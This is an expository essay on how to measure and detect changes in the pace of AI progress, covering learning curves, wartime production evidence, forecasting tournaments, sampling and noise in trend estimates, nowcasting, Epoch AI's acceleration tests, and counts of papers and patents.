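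Solar power shows how a change in production growth could distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time of solar production at roughly three years, a growth rate of 0.23 a year in natural logarithms. With log cost falling by 0.10 a year, Wright's exponent is about −0.43, so each doubling of cumulative production goes with a 26% fall in cost. Both laws describe that history equally well. If production started doubling every two years, cost would keep falling by about 10% a year under Moore's law, but under Wright's law the annual fall would eventually reach about 14%. Nagy and colleagues say that choosing between the laws would require enough cases in which production departs from exponential growth, and their database had too few.

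The same ambiguity affects any AI proxy that has grown steadily. If papers and benchmark results rose together, an observer cannot tell whether progress depends on the number of papers or simply continues with time. The two explanations lead to different predictions only after the trend breaks, which is when people most want to use the proxy.

### Wartime production as a natural experiment

The Second World War provided the kind of break that Nagy and colleagues lacked. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used it in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* to estimate how much of the fall in costs came from experience (cumulative production) and how much would have happened anyway.

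In peacetime, causation can run both ways. Experience may lower costs, but lower costs also lead people to buy more, which adds to experience. Lafond and colleagues show the effect with a simple model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose that cost falls at rate h for reasons unrelated to production, that the true effect of experience is w, that demand would grow at rate d if prices stayed the same, and that a 1% price cut raises demand by ε per cent. If production grows exponentially and an analyst ignores the other influences, then, leaving out the minus sign,

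measured exponent = (h + wd) / (hε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect, so w is zero. If h is 0.05, d is 0.10 and ε is 1, the measured exponent is 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. The analyst would conclude that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 21%, although production has contributed nothing. Paper counts could mislead similarly. If advances in AI attract researchers, papers will increase alongside progress even if the additional papers contribute little to it.

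Adding time to the regression alongside experience works badly as a remedy in ordinary data, because adding up production smooths out its ups and downs and makes the logarithm of experience almost a straight line in time. Lafond and colleagues give an example from the US Air Forces between January 1942 and January 1944, when production was still growing roughly exponentially. Monthly growth in production varied by about 0.047, but monthly growth in experience varied by only 0.006. The regression can then barely separate the effect of experience from that of time, and its estimates can swing wildly.

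The war helped with both difficulties. Military need drove demand far more than price did, and production rose very fast before levelling off and falling. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month in September, and cut output sharply by the spring of 1944. The labour needed per car fell more or less continuously, even as output dropped. This suggests that cumulative production mattered more than its current scale.

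One such car could not separate experience from time, so Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data:

- monthly labour productivity for 152 types of aircraft, ships and vehicles
- early and late costs for 523 military products
- contract price indices for ten parts of the War Department

They found that experience and time each accounted for about half of the average fall in costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, the version they published in the *Journal of Economic History* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022), reaches the same conclusion. Wright's law therefore seems to describe a real effect, but an analyst who attributed the whole fall to experience would have overstated its effect by about a factor of two.

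The experiment wasn't perfect, because efficient firms could hope for more orders, so costs may still have influenced who produced what. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, they assumed it equalled 20% of wartime production. The effect of experience varied widely between products, and experience may be a proxy for something else that grew with it, such as research. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier study of Liberty cargo ships, which found that most of the gain in labour productivity came from more machinery and other capital.

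Even so, they could get further than most people who study AI proxies, because they had hundreds of products whose output changed at different times, and the cause of those changes had little to do with manufacturing costs. Nobody can repeat the analysis with a single worldwide count of AI papers and no comparable shock.

### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Forecast errors are another way to look for departures from a trend, if the forecasters have already allowed for steady growth. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament with prize money. Its 111 questions, including the reinforcement-learning question in the table above, covered benchmark results, computing power, paper counts and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

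In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked for bias in the forecasts for the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Each forecast was a probability distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of their forecast distributions. The results of all 69 questions together fitted this pattern.

The overall figure hid opposite errors. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and paper counts. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. Prieto suggests that AI may have improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it received and its effects on the world lagged behind.

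If that is right, it is a reason against using paper counts to track benchmark progress over short periods. If the two were closely connected, faster benchmark progress than forecast would have come with more papers than forecast, but in the tournament it came with fewer. However, the same result could occur even if both had grown exactly as before, if forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks and too optimistic about papers.

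*The next five years*, Hobbhahn's essay for a Metaculus contest, offers some evidence of such caution. It compares forecasts for two benchmarks, ImageNet for image recognition and WikiText for language modelling, with earlier results. In both cases, AI systems had beaten the latest forecast by a wide margin before the question closed. The forecasts for 2026 also rose less steeply than a straight line through the previous years. Hobbhahn thought forecasters might be too conservative, but he offered two other explanations. Going from 95% to 100% on a test may be much harder than going from 65% to 70%, and the questions only allowed models without additional training data, a category he expected researchers to care less about.

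Prieto himself has doubts about what the tournament shows. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. As far as he could tell, most of those machines run scientific simulations and do little to speed up AI, and some of the fastest lack graphics processors, the chips that AI developers mainly use. He also suspects that the number of papers on a narrow subject over six months depends more on conference dates than on underlying growth. If so, forecasters may have missed a seasonal pattern rather than a change in the pace of research.

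The forecasts weren't very accurate either. Prieto used a scoring rule that gives zero to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range of answers. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions that had resolved on Metaculus. When forecasts were too high, the result was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution than between there and the middle, so the forecasters were badly overconfident in those cases. Prieto found no clear pattern behind the largest errors, and nobody else had thoroughly checked his analysis. An earlier review from July 2021 covered 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

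The timing also limits what the tournament can show about AI today. Most of the forecasts came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prieto thought that period felt qualitatively different from mid-2023.

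## How often should a proxy be measured?

Frequent readings only help if they contain new information. o1 held the best ECI score for three months, so redrawing a chart of the best score every day during that time would have added nothing. Dividing a yearly patent count by twelve gives monthly figures but no information about any particular month. A running twelve-month total is only slightly better, since each new value shares eleven of its twelve months with the previous one.

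### What extra readings are worth

Suppose that an observer takes n evenly spaced readings of a proxy over T years and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The slope of that line is the estimated growth rate. If each reading misses the true line by a random amount with standard deviation s, the slope has a standard error (its typical distance from the true growth rate) of

standard error = s / √(Σ(t_i − t̄)²)

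where t_i is the date of each reading and t̄ is the middle of the span. For evenly spaced readings, the average squared distance from the middle is about T²/12, so the sum is about nT²/12, and

standard error ≈ s√12 / (T√n)

With 10% noise (s = 0.10) over two years, 24 monthly readings give a standard error of about 0.035 a year, and eight quarterly readings give about 0.061. If the proxy grows by 0.20 a year, the estimate from monthly readings will usually fall between 0.13 and 0.27, which means a doubling time between 2.6 and 5.4 years. With quarterly readings, the estimated doubling time will usually fall between about two and nine years.

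A longer span improves the slope estimate more than extra readings do, because readings near the ends of the span influence the slope most and those near the middle have almost no influence. Doubling the number of readings within a span divides the standard error by 1.4. Doubling the span at the same frequency divides it by 2.8, because it also doubles the number of readings. To get the same gain without waiting, an observer would have to take readings eight times as often. Four years of quarterly readings give a standard error of 0.022, which is lower than that from two years of monthly readings, even though there are 16 readings instead of 24.

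A long span gives the average pace over several years, but people usually want to know the current pace. Over six months, monthly readings with 10% noise give a standard error of about 0.28 a year, which is too large to be useful for a proxy that grows by 0.20 a year. Halving the noise would reduce this error as much as quadrupling the number of readings.

A change in the growth rate is even harder to detect. If the observer compares growth in the first year with growth in the second, each year covers half the span and has half the readings, so the standard error of its growth rate is 2.8 times that of the overall rate. Taking the difference between the two years multiplies the standard error by another 1.4, which makes it four times that of the overall rate, or 0.14 a year with monthly readings. Growth would have to jump from 0.20 to about 0.48 a year before the change reached two standard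 errors.

### Correlated errors

These calculations assume that each reading's error is independent of the last. But whatever pushes a proxy above its trend one month often keeps it there for several more, as when a fashionable subject produces a wave of papers. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, warns that correlated errors can create convincing trends where none exist. He notes that if the correlation between successive errors is about 0.6 or more, the real standard error of a slope is more than twice the usual estimate.

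Climate scientists correct for this with the equivalent sample size, an estimate of how many independent readings a correlated series is worth. Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* recommends using that number when testing a trend. If ρ is the correlation between consecutive errors, and it fades steadily with time, a common approximation is

equivalent sample size ≈ n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ at 0.6, 24 monthly readings are only as informative as six independent ones. Taking readings more often adds little information, because the errors in closer readings are more strongly correlated. A correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring months implies about 0.22 between neighbouring quarters and 0.89 between neighbouring weeks. The table compares independent and correlated errors over two years, again with 10% noise.

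| Frequency | Readings | Standard error, independent errors | Equivalent sample size, correlated errors | Standard error, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 8 | 0.061 | 5.2 | 0.076 |
| Monthly | 24 | 0.035 | 6.0 | 0.071 |
| Weekly | 104 | 0.017 | 6.1 | 0.070 |

When errors are correlated, taking thirteen times as many readings reduces the standard error by only 8%. For a proxy like this one, measuring more than about once a month isn't worthwhile, and measuring quarterly loses little.

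In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, shocks never fade. The best estimate of the growth rate is then the total change divided by the number of years, which depends only on the first and last readings. Its standard error is K/√T, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and T is the number of years, so more readings over the same period don't reduce it. With K at 0.10 and two years of data, the standard error is 0.071 whether readings are daily or yearly. The readings in between still help to estimate K, and so to judge whether a new movement is unusual.

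Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied how many years of environmental data are needed to detect a trend. The number depends on the size of the trend and on how variable and how correlated the noise is.

### Deadlines, delays and irregular releases

Monthly paper counts may rise and fall with the conference calendar, as Prieto suspected when he reviewed the Metaculus tournament. The usual remedy for a seasonal pattern is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but this makes the series slow to react. If growth speeds up at the start of January, the comparison for March still covers nine months at the old pace and three at the new one.

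Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier also fails if a deadline moves. Suppose authors submit 1,500 papers in May, just before a deadline, and 1,000 in June. The next year the field grows by 20%, but the deadline moves to June, so 1,200 papers arrive in May and 1,800 in June. Submissions are then down 20% for May and up 80% for June. The total for the two months is up by the correct 20%, so in this case a two-month count is better than a monthly one.

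Delay is a separate problem from frequency, as the patent data showed. Benchmark results usually arrive much faster than patent data, but not immediately. The Decoder reports that reliable evaluation is difficult just after a model's release, when interest is highest. OpenAI, for instance, could run only 477 of the 500 problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. An index also needs several results for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

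Revisions distort growth estimates most when the data cover a short span. The latest readings are usually the ones revised, and they affect the slope most because they are at the end of the line. Revising the last of 24 monthly readings by 10% changes the estimated growth rate by 0.012 a year, but the same revision changes it by 0.17 a year if the estimate uses only the last six months.

AI models also come out at irregular intervals, and more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose the best system inside the labs improves steadily by 12 points a year, and the labs release their best system every six months in the first year and every two months in the second. The best public system doesn't improve between releases, so it trails the best internal one by an average of three points in the first year and one point in the second. Its average score therefore rises by 14 points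 between the two years, although the labs' rate of progress hasn't changed. The number of record-breaking models also triples, from two a year to six. Measured growth returns to 12 points a year once the new schedule is established, but an observer may already have mistaken the temporary rise for an acceleration.

### How economists estimate the present

Economists have long worked with data that arrive at different times and frequencies. *Nowcasting with Daily Data* (Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues, 2012) points out that, unlike weather forecasters, who know today's weather, economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past. Statisticians publish the first official estimate of US GDP about a month after the quarter ends and revise it later. Nowcasting means estimating the current value of such a slow series from faster ones. *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with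 an Application to Nowcasting* (2020) cites a prominent example, a model with 36 series of different frequencies that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has used.

Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, explain how the standard models work. They treat the state of the economy as a hidden quantity that affects every series to some degree. Before each release, the model predicts what the new figure will be. The difference between the figure and the prediction is the "news", and the nowcast changes by a weighted sum of the news:

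change in nowcast = Σ (weight × (published figure − predicted figure))

If a figure comes out exactly as predicted, the nowcast stays the same, however important the series is. The weight given to a prediction error depends on how closely the series follows the target and on how much information the model already has.

An invented example shows how this balances quick, noisy series against slow, accurate ones. A model's growth forecast is 2%, with a standard deviation of one point. A survey then gives an estimate of 4%, with a standard error of two points. The survey's best weight is the model's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the nowcast rises by 0.2 × 2 to 2.4%. Two weeks later, a production series gives an estimate of 3%, with a standard error of half a point. Its weight of 0.76 raises the nowcast to 2.86%.

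If the production figure had come first, the final nowcast would still have been 2.86%, but the survey would have received a weight of only 0.05 and would hardly have affected it. A poor series can be valuable simply because it arrives early. In the data Bańbura and colleagues use, one business survey comes out ten days before the end of the month it covers, industrial production 14 days after, and trade figures 43 days after. They report that surveys matter most early in the quarter, before production data are available.

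Speed alone doesn't make a proxy useful, however. In a test on US GDP, daily financial data such as share prices and interest rates did not make the nowcast more accurate. Earlier results also showed that GDP forecasts clearly beat a simple assumption of constant growth only at very short horizons, mainly for the current quarter.

### The Weekly Economic Index

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, quarterly GDP and even monthly statistics came out too slowly to be much use. Lewis, Mertens and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Real Activity Using a Weekly Economic Index*, combined ten weekly series on the US economy, including retail sales, unemployment claims, steel production, fuel sales and rail traffic. They compared each week with the same week a year earlier to remove most of the seasonal pattern. They then took the weighted average that best captured the series' common movement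 and scaled it to match yearly GDP growth.

Continuing unemployment claims have the largest weight in the index by Lewis and colleagues, but are also the last series to arrive, 12 days after the end of the week. Lewis and colleagues therefore publish early estimates from the series already available. The first comes after three days and uses retail sales, steel and consumer confidence. The second comes after five days and adds five more series.

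In the years before the pandemic, the three-day estimate would typically have differed from the final value by 0.26 percentage points, and the five-day estimate by 0.10. Between March and August 2020, the typical differences were about five times as large, at 1.39 and 0.48. The ten-day estimate was less accurate than the five-day one then, with a typical difference of 0.72, because the newly added series on temporary staffing made the economy look too strong. Early estimates were least reliable when people needed them most, although the economy was also moving far more. The index fell from 1.07% to −3.31% in a single week in March and reached −11.45% in late April.

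No single series would have been a safe substitute for the index. Retail sales surged in the week the economy began to collapse, because people were stocking up on household goods. Lewis and colleagues also left out air traffic, cinema takings and restaurant reservations. These series had short histories, and people had started following them because those industries were suffering most, so including them would have made the whole economy look worse than it was. An AI index built from the fastest-rising benchmarks would similarly make overall progress look faster than it is.

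The index did well in its first big test. Sixteen days after the end of the second quarter of 2020, it implied that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 33.1%. The first official estimate, two weeks later, was 32.9%, and the next was 31.7%. For growth over a single quarter, the index's typical error between 2010 and 2019 was about 2.3 points at an annual rate, compared with 1.3 for the first official estimate. Sometimes, though, the index was closer to the revised GDP figure. For the year to the first quarter of 2019, it indicated growth of 2.00%, while the first official estimate was 3.21% and the revised figure was 2.27%. In a later version of the paper, Lewis and colleagues report that the index performed less well in the second half of 2020.

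Weekly values still vary a good deal. The Dallas Fed's *Weekly Economic Index* (2026) fell from 3.73% to 3.07% in one week of September 2026, when its 13-week average was 2.83%. In late November, the Dallas Fed put that average at 3.13%, compared with GDP growth of 2.29% over the year to the third quarter. A reader who wants the trend needs the 13-week average, so the smoothed weekly index describes roughly a quarter.

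Nowcasting could work for AI data that are published late. A forecaster might use this month's arXiv submissions to estimate a yearly paper count, much as the Metaculus crowd did when most of 2019 was over. AI progress itself is harder to nowcast because no official figure for it is ever published. The Weekly Economic Index weights its ten series by how they move together, and one could weight AI proxies the same way. But the index takes its scale from GDP, and the evidence that it works also comes from GDP.

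### Has AI progress sped up?

The most thorough test for a change of pace in AI so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which came out in April. It uses four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

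Because models come out irregularly, Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. The first includes only models that set a record when they came out. The second includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third is daily and carries the best score forward until a new model beats it. The fourth is also daily, but the score rises in a straight line from each record to the next.

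The straight lines remove the distortion from more frequent releases. In the example where laboratories switch from six-monthly to two-monthly releases, the interpolated frontier rises by exactly 12 points between the two years. But drawing each line requires the next record, so anyone following progress in real time is always missing the most recent stretch.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version of the data. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation.

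| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with a bend if the data justify it | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
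| Power of time | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date (June 2024 for the ECI) and measured the error on later data. It then added the next observation, refitted the curve, and repeated this to the end of the series. Epoch had decided in advance that its main criterion would be the error over the following six months, a period long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test with the limited history available.

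Finally, Epoch checked whether the ranking depended on a few observations. For the release-based versions, it removed one model at a time. For the daily versions, it removed a continuous tenth of the data, which is sensible because neighbouring days contain nearly the same information, so removing a single day would change almost nothing. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

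The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models performed best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several accelerating curves performed about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

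WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. This may be because developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, or because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to reveal a break. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

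The conclusions held in all four versions of the data, so more frequent releases are unlikely to explain the result. The versions mostly draw on the same models and scores, though, so they aren't four separate confirmations. Testing on later data guards against curves that fit the past too closely, but Epoch chose the list of curves in 2026, when it already knew about reasoning models. In June 2024 nobody outside the laboratories could have drawn a separate line for them. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether an observer could have noticed at the time.

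### How soon could an observer notice?

Ho and colleagues tried to answer this question with simulated data, in which they knew when the pace changed. In their basic example, the capability of AI models rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmarks become harder at a constant rate. Their illustrative settings have 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and very low and very high scores are excluded.

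The detector's only input is these scores. It estimates each model's capability, picks out the frontier models, and fits a line with one bend, estimating the date of the bend as well. If the line is steeper after the bend than before it by more than a set factor, the detector reports an acceleration.

With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and an eightfold speed-up took slightly longer to detect than a fourfold one.

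The detector also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data without any acceleration, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not to prove them. In a summary for Epoch AI's website, they write that they can "reliably detect" a twofold speed-up within two to three months, without mentioning the false alarms.

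Suppose the pace doubles in one period out of ten and the detector never misses a doubling. In 100 periods it would correctly report ten accelerations but also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. If an observer already thought an acceleration was 50% likely, an alarm would raise that probability to about 72%.

Checking a proxy more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 46% chance of raising at least one in twelve independent monthly checks, and a 93% chance in 52 weekly ones. Successive checks mostly use the same data, so the real figures would be lower, but still above 5%. Sequential tests control the overall risk by setting a stricter standard for each check. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest such tests as an improvement.

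The simulation probably made acceleration easier to detect than it would be in reality. The simulated acceleration was sudden, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a real one might be more gradual. The simulated noise was also independent from one model to the next, and there was no delay between a model's release and its scores.

On real benchmark results, the detector placed the bend in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. The threshold was 2, so the detector would not have raised an alarm. A slightly lower threshold would have caught the acceleration but also produced even more false alarms.

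The date is also puzzling, because the first reasoning models came out only in September 2024. Part of the gap may come from fitting a bent line with no break in it. Epoch AI's later study found a jump as well as a faster pace, and an unbroken line has to steepen before a jump to meet it. Whichever date is right, the change would have been hard to see at the time. Ho and colleagues calculate that a straight line through the frontier models available at the start of September 2024, five months after the estimated bend, would still have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

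## How well have papers and patents tracked AI progress?

The capability scores in which Epoch AI looked for an acceleration go back only a few years, but papers and patents go back decades. They are also easy to count, because publishers and patent offices keep public, dated records. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, regard patents as a more objective record of invention than an expert's list of important innovations, because examiners apply formal criteria to every patent. Trends can also show up early in papers. Glavackij and colleagues cite research in which trends appeared in scientific articles nine years before they appeared in web searches and news articles.

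Glavackij and colleagues also point out that counts depend on how somebody has assigned documents to technologies, and that they give every document the same weight, although a minority account for most of the value. Patent counts also miss inventions that companies keep secret or that can't legally be patented.

### A model of papers, computing power and researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk tried to explain the growth of AI papers and patents from the resources behind them. They took the number of papers per year from the "artificial intelligence" category of Web of Science, a database of journals, conference proceedings and books. For patents, they searched Espacenet, the European Patent Office's public database, for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Their model is a standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

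Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the yearly output of papers or patents, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A covers everything else that affects productivity. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both K and L doubles Y.

To estimate K, they added up US private investment in computers, converted the dollars into operations per second at each year's prices, and subtracted depreciation. For L, they used the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in US census data. Both series cover far more than AI, but this doesn't matter if AI's share of each stays constant, because A absorbs any constant factor.

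Douglas and Verstyuk derived the exponent of 0.2 from 2017 figures for the US scientific research and development services industry, where pay made up about 80% of value added. In a competitive market, a company pays for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output. Under this formula, the last unit of K adds 0.2 × Y/K, so all K units together earn 0.2 × Y, or 20% of the value produced, and the other 80% goes to staff. The exponents therefore equal the shares of an industry's income that go to capital and staff.

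They had a good reason not to fit the exponent to the papers and patents. Managers may buy more computers and hire more people when they see research becoming more productive, and a regression would then attribute to the computers and staff a gain that came from A. Using separate data also strengthens the study because the exponent can't then be the result of two trends that happened to rise together.

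The exponent of 0.2 is uncertain. It covers everything except pay, including buildings and energy, so Douglas and Verstyuk suggest it could be an upper bound for computing. It also describes a single year, while capital's share of income in the whole economy has risen over recent decades. The exponent also depends heavily on the choice of industry. For the US economy as a whole it would be about 0.45, and a two-year doubling of computing power would imply a doubling of papers every 4.4 years.

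### From two years to ten

With an exponent of 0.2, output takes five times as long to double as computing power does. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, so papers and patents should double every ten, the rate Douglas and Verstyuk report for both. They present this relationship as a simple explanation of the 5:1 ratio between the doubling times.

However, the explanation only works if the number of researchers doesn't grow. With growth measured in logarithms, the model gives

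growth of Y = growth of A + 0.2 × growth of K + 0.8 × growth of L

The table shows the effect of L when computing power doubles every two years and A is constant.

| Growth of L per year | Doubling time of papers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 years |
| 2% | 8.1 years |
| 4% | 6.8 years |
| 6% | 5.9 years |

L did grow. In the employment data that Douglas and Verstyuk use, the number of computer scientists and analysts rose faster than total US employment, although the growth slowed substantially after 2000. If L grew by 4% a year and papers doubled only every ten years, then either A fell by 3.2% a year, which would mean that research was becoming less productive, or computing power doubled only every 3.7 years.

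The fits themselves don't have this flaw, because they use the actual series for K and L. For each measure of output, Douglas and Verstyuk estimated only the average level of A, and that level moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

| Measure of output | R² | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.93 | 25 |
| Papers | 0.88 | 26 |
| Computer chess rating | 0.79 | 22 |
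| Benchmark index | 0.73 | 14 |
| Language modelling | 0.71 | 9 |
| Image classification | 0.66 | 12 |

Unrelated series that grow steadily can produce values as impressive as those for papers and patents. Douglas and Verstyuk compare their model with a doubling every two years, which is an easy baseline to beat; a plain exponential trend would be harder. The data also have only one value per decade before 2000, so the study's five decades probably include about three observations from the twentieth century.

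The model's predictions also grow faster than the actual numbers of papers and patents, which are mostly above the predictions in the early years and below them in the last decade. A growing L combined with a falling A would produce this pattern.

### A benchmark index that lost its source

Single benchmarks have a maximum score, so Douglas and Verstyuk built an index that could add new ones. They used Papers With Code, a website that listed the best published result for each combination of task and dataset. On 23 November 2024 it had 8,858 usable combinations, but only 1,106 of them had ten or more results.

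They calculated the index for every day. For each benchmark with a new record that day, they measured the improvement over the old record as a percentage. They averaged these improvements, giving more weight to benchmarks with more results so far, and adjusted the average for the number of records:

growth of the index = average improvement × (benchmarks with a new record that day / benchmarks added in the past year)

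Suppose that models set records on two benchmarks in one day. One record is 10% better than the old one, on a benchmark with 30 results, and the other is 4% better, on a benchmark with 10 results. The average improvement, weighted by number of results, is 8.5%. If Papers With Code added 500 benchmarks in the past year, the index rises by 8.5% × 2/500, or 0.034%.

Under this formula, the index can grow faster just because researchers add fewer benchmarks. Over a year, it grows by roughly the average improvement times the number of records per new benchmark. If researchers set 1,000 records that average a 10% improvement and add 400 benchmarks, the logarithm of the index rises by about 0.25. With the same records but only 200 new benchmarks, it rises by about 0.5.

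The result also depends on how a benchmark reports its scores. Raising the record accuracy from 90% to 95% is a 5.6% improvement. If the benchmark reports the error rate instead, the same result lowers the record from 10% to 5%, a 50% improvement. Douglas and Verstyuk tried six versions of the index with different weights, but all of them use these percentage improvements.

Douglas and Verstyuk expected that others could continue the index indefinitely, but its source, the site Papers with Code, closed within eight months of their download. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) says that Meta shut the site down in July 2025. It also reports that the site's tables of records are gone and that its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Codesota runs a competing service, so it has an interest in emphasising the loss, but Coursera's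 *papers with code* gives the same date and adds that the old data are still publicly available.

An engineer at Hugging Face is trying to rebuild the site. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r explains that AI agents extract the results from papers and he checks them himself, but so far he has covered only high-impact papers. Researchers can still reproduce the index for the years it covered. To extend it, they would have to add data from a source that selects papers differently, and the switch could easily be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

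### Ten years against three

Papers double every ten years, while the benchmark index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. If the index is a power of the paper count, the exponent is the ratio of the two doubling times, about 3.3 to 4. Each time the number of papers doubled, the index would rise ten- to sixteenfold.

An exponent this large makes papers hard to use as a proxy, because it magnifies every error in the count. If the number of papers doubles every ten years, it grows by about 7% a year, and the index grows by between 26% and 32% a year. Overestimating the growth in papers by two percentage points would lead to overestimating the growth of the index by about eight to ten points.

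The exponent is also up to eight times the 0.5 that Rescher proposed for important results. The two figures are compatible because Rescher was counting important findings, whereas the index multiplies percentage improvements in test scores.

The exponent also doesn't show that papers are a powerful cause of progress. If its true value were 0.5, growth in papers would account for only about an eighth to a seventh of the growth in the index, and the rest would come from other causes, such as more computing power per model. Because both series rose steadily, we can't distinguish this case from an exponent of 4 using the doubling times alone.

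Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different periods. The ten-year figure for papers covers about five decades, while the index begins in 2009. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of computing rose sharply after about 2010, a rise that their estimate of K leaves out. They cite Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who found that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every 18 months before 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022. With an exponent of 0.2, a six-month doubling implies that output doubles every 2.5 years, close to the rate of the index.

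Faster growth in computing would therefore bring the model closer to the benchmark results and to patents, which have grown about as fast as the index since 2012. Stanford HAI's patent counts are consistent with this, growing 29% a year and so doubling every 2.7 years. But Douglas and Verstyuk note that the adjustment would not improve the fit for papers. By this count, papers kept growing at their old pace through the decade in which AI changed most, so an observer who relied on them would have missed the acceleration.

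### The definition can decide the answer

A different count of papers would have made AI's growth look very different. The Web of Science figures imply that the yearly number of AI papers grew about 32-fold in fifty years. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's essay on information overload, puts the increase for most scientific disciplines at about 16-fold. By these figures, AI papers doubled every 10 years, only slightly faster than the 12.5 years for science in general.

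The number of papers has grown much faster on arXiv than in Web of Science. In 2023, Mario Krenn and colleagues estimated that the number of papers per month in arXiv's AI and machine-learning categories was doubling about every 23 months. Using that figure instead of the ten years for Web of Science reduces the exponent for the benchmark index from 3.3–4 to 0.6–0.8. By these estimates, the benchmark index grows more slowly than the arXiv paper count but faster than the Web of Science count.

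Web of Science assigns categories to whole journals and conference series, so it can miss AI papers in medical journals, for example. The arXiv count also rises when researchers who used to publish elsewhere start posting there, so it probably exaggerates the growth of the field. The arXiv count has also grown unevenly. A 23-month doubling time would have meant growth of about 50% between the third quarter of 2020 and the second half of 2021, but the count grew by at most about 20%. The forecasters described earlier expected too many AI papers in this period.

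The same problem affects patents. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four definitions of an AI patent to US patents from 1990 to 2019.

| Definition | How it finds AI patents | Patents | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | AI terms in the text | 67,187 | Speeding up |
| World Intellectual Property Organization | Classification codes, keywords and fields of application | 158,652 | Speeding up |
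| Science | Citation links to AI research | 178,004 | Slowing down |
| US patent office | Machine learning | 595,047 | Slowing down |

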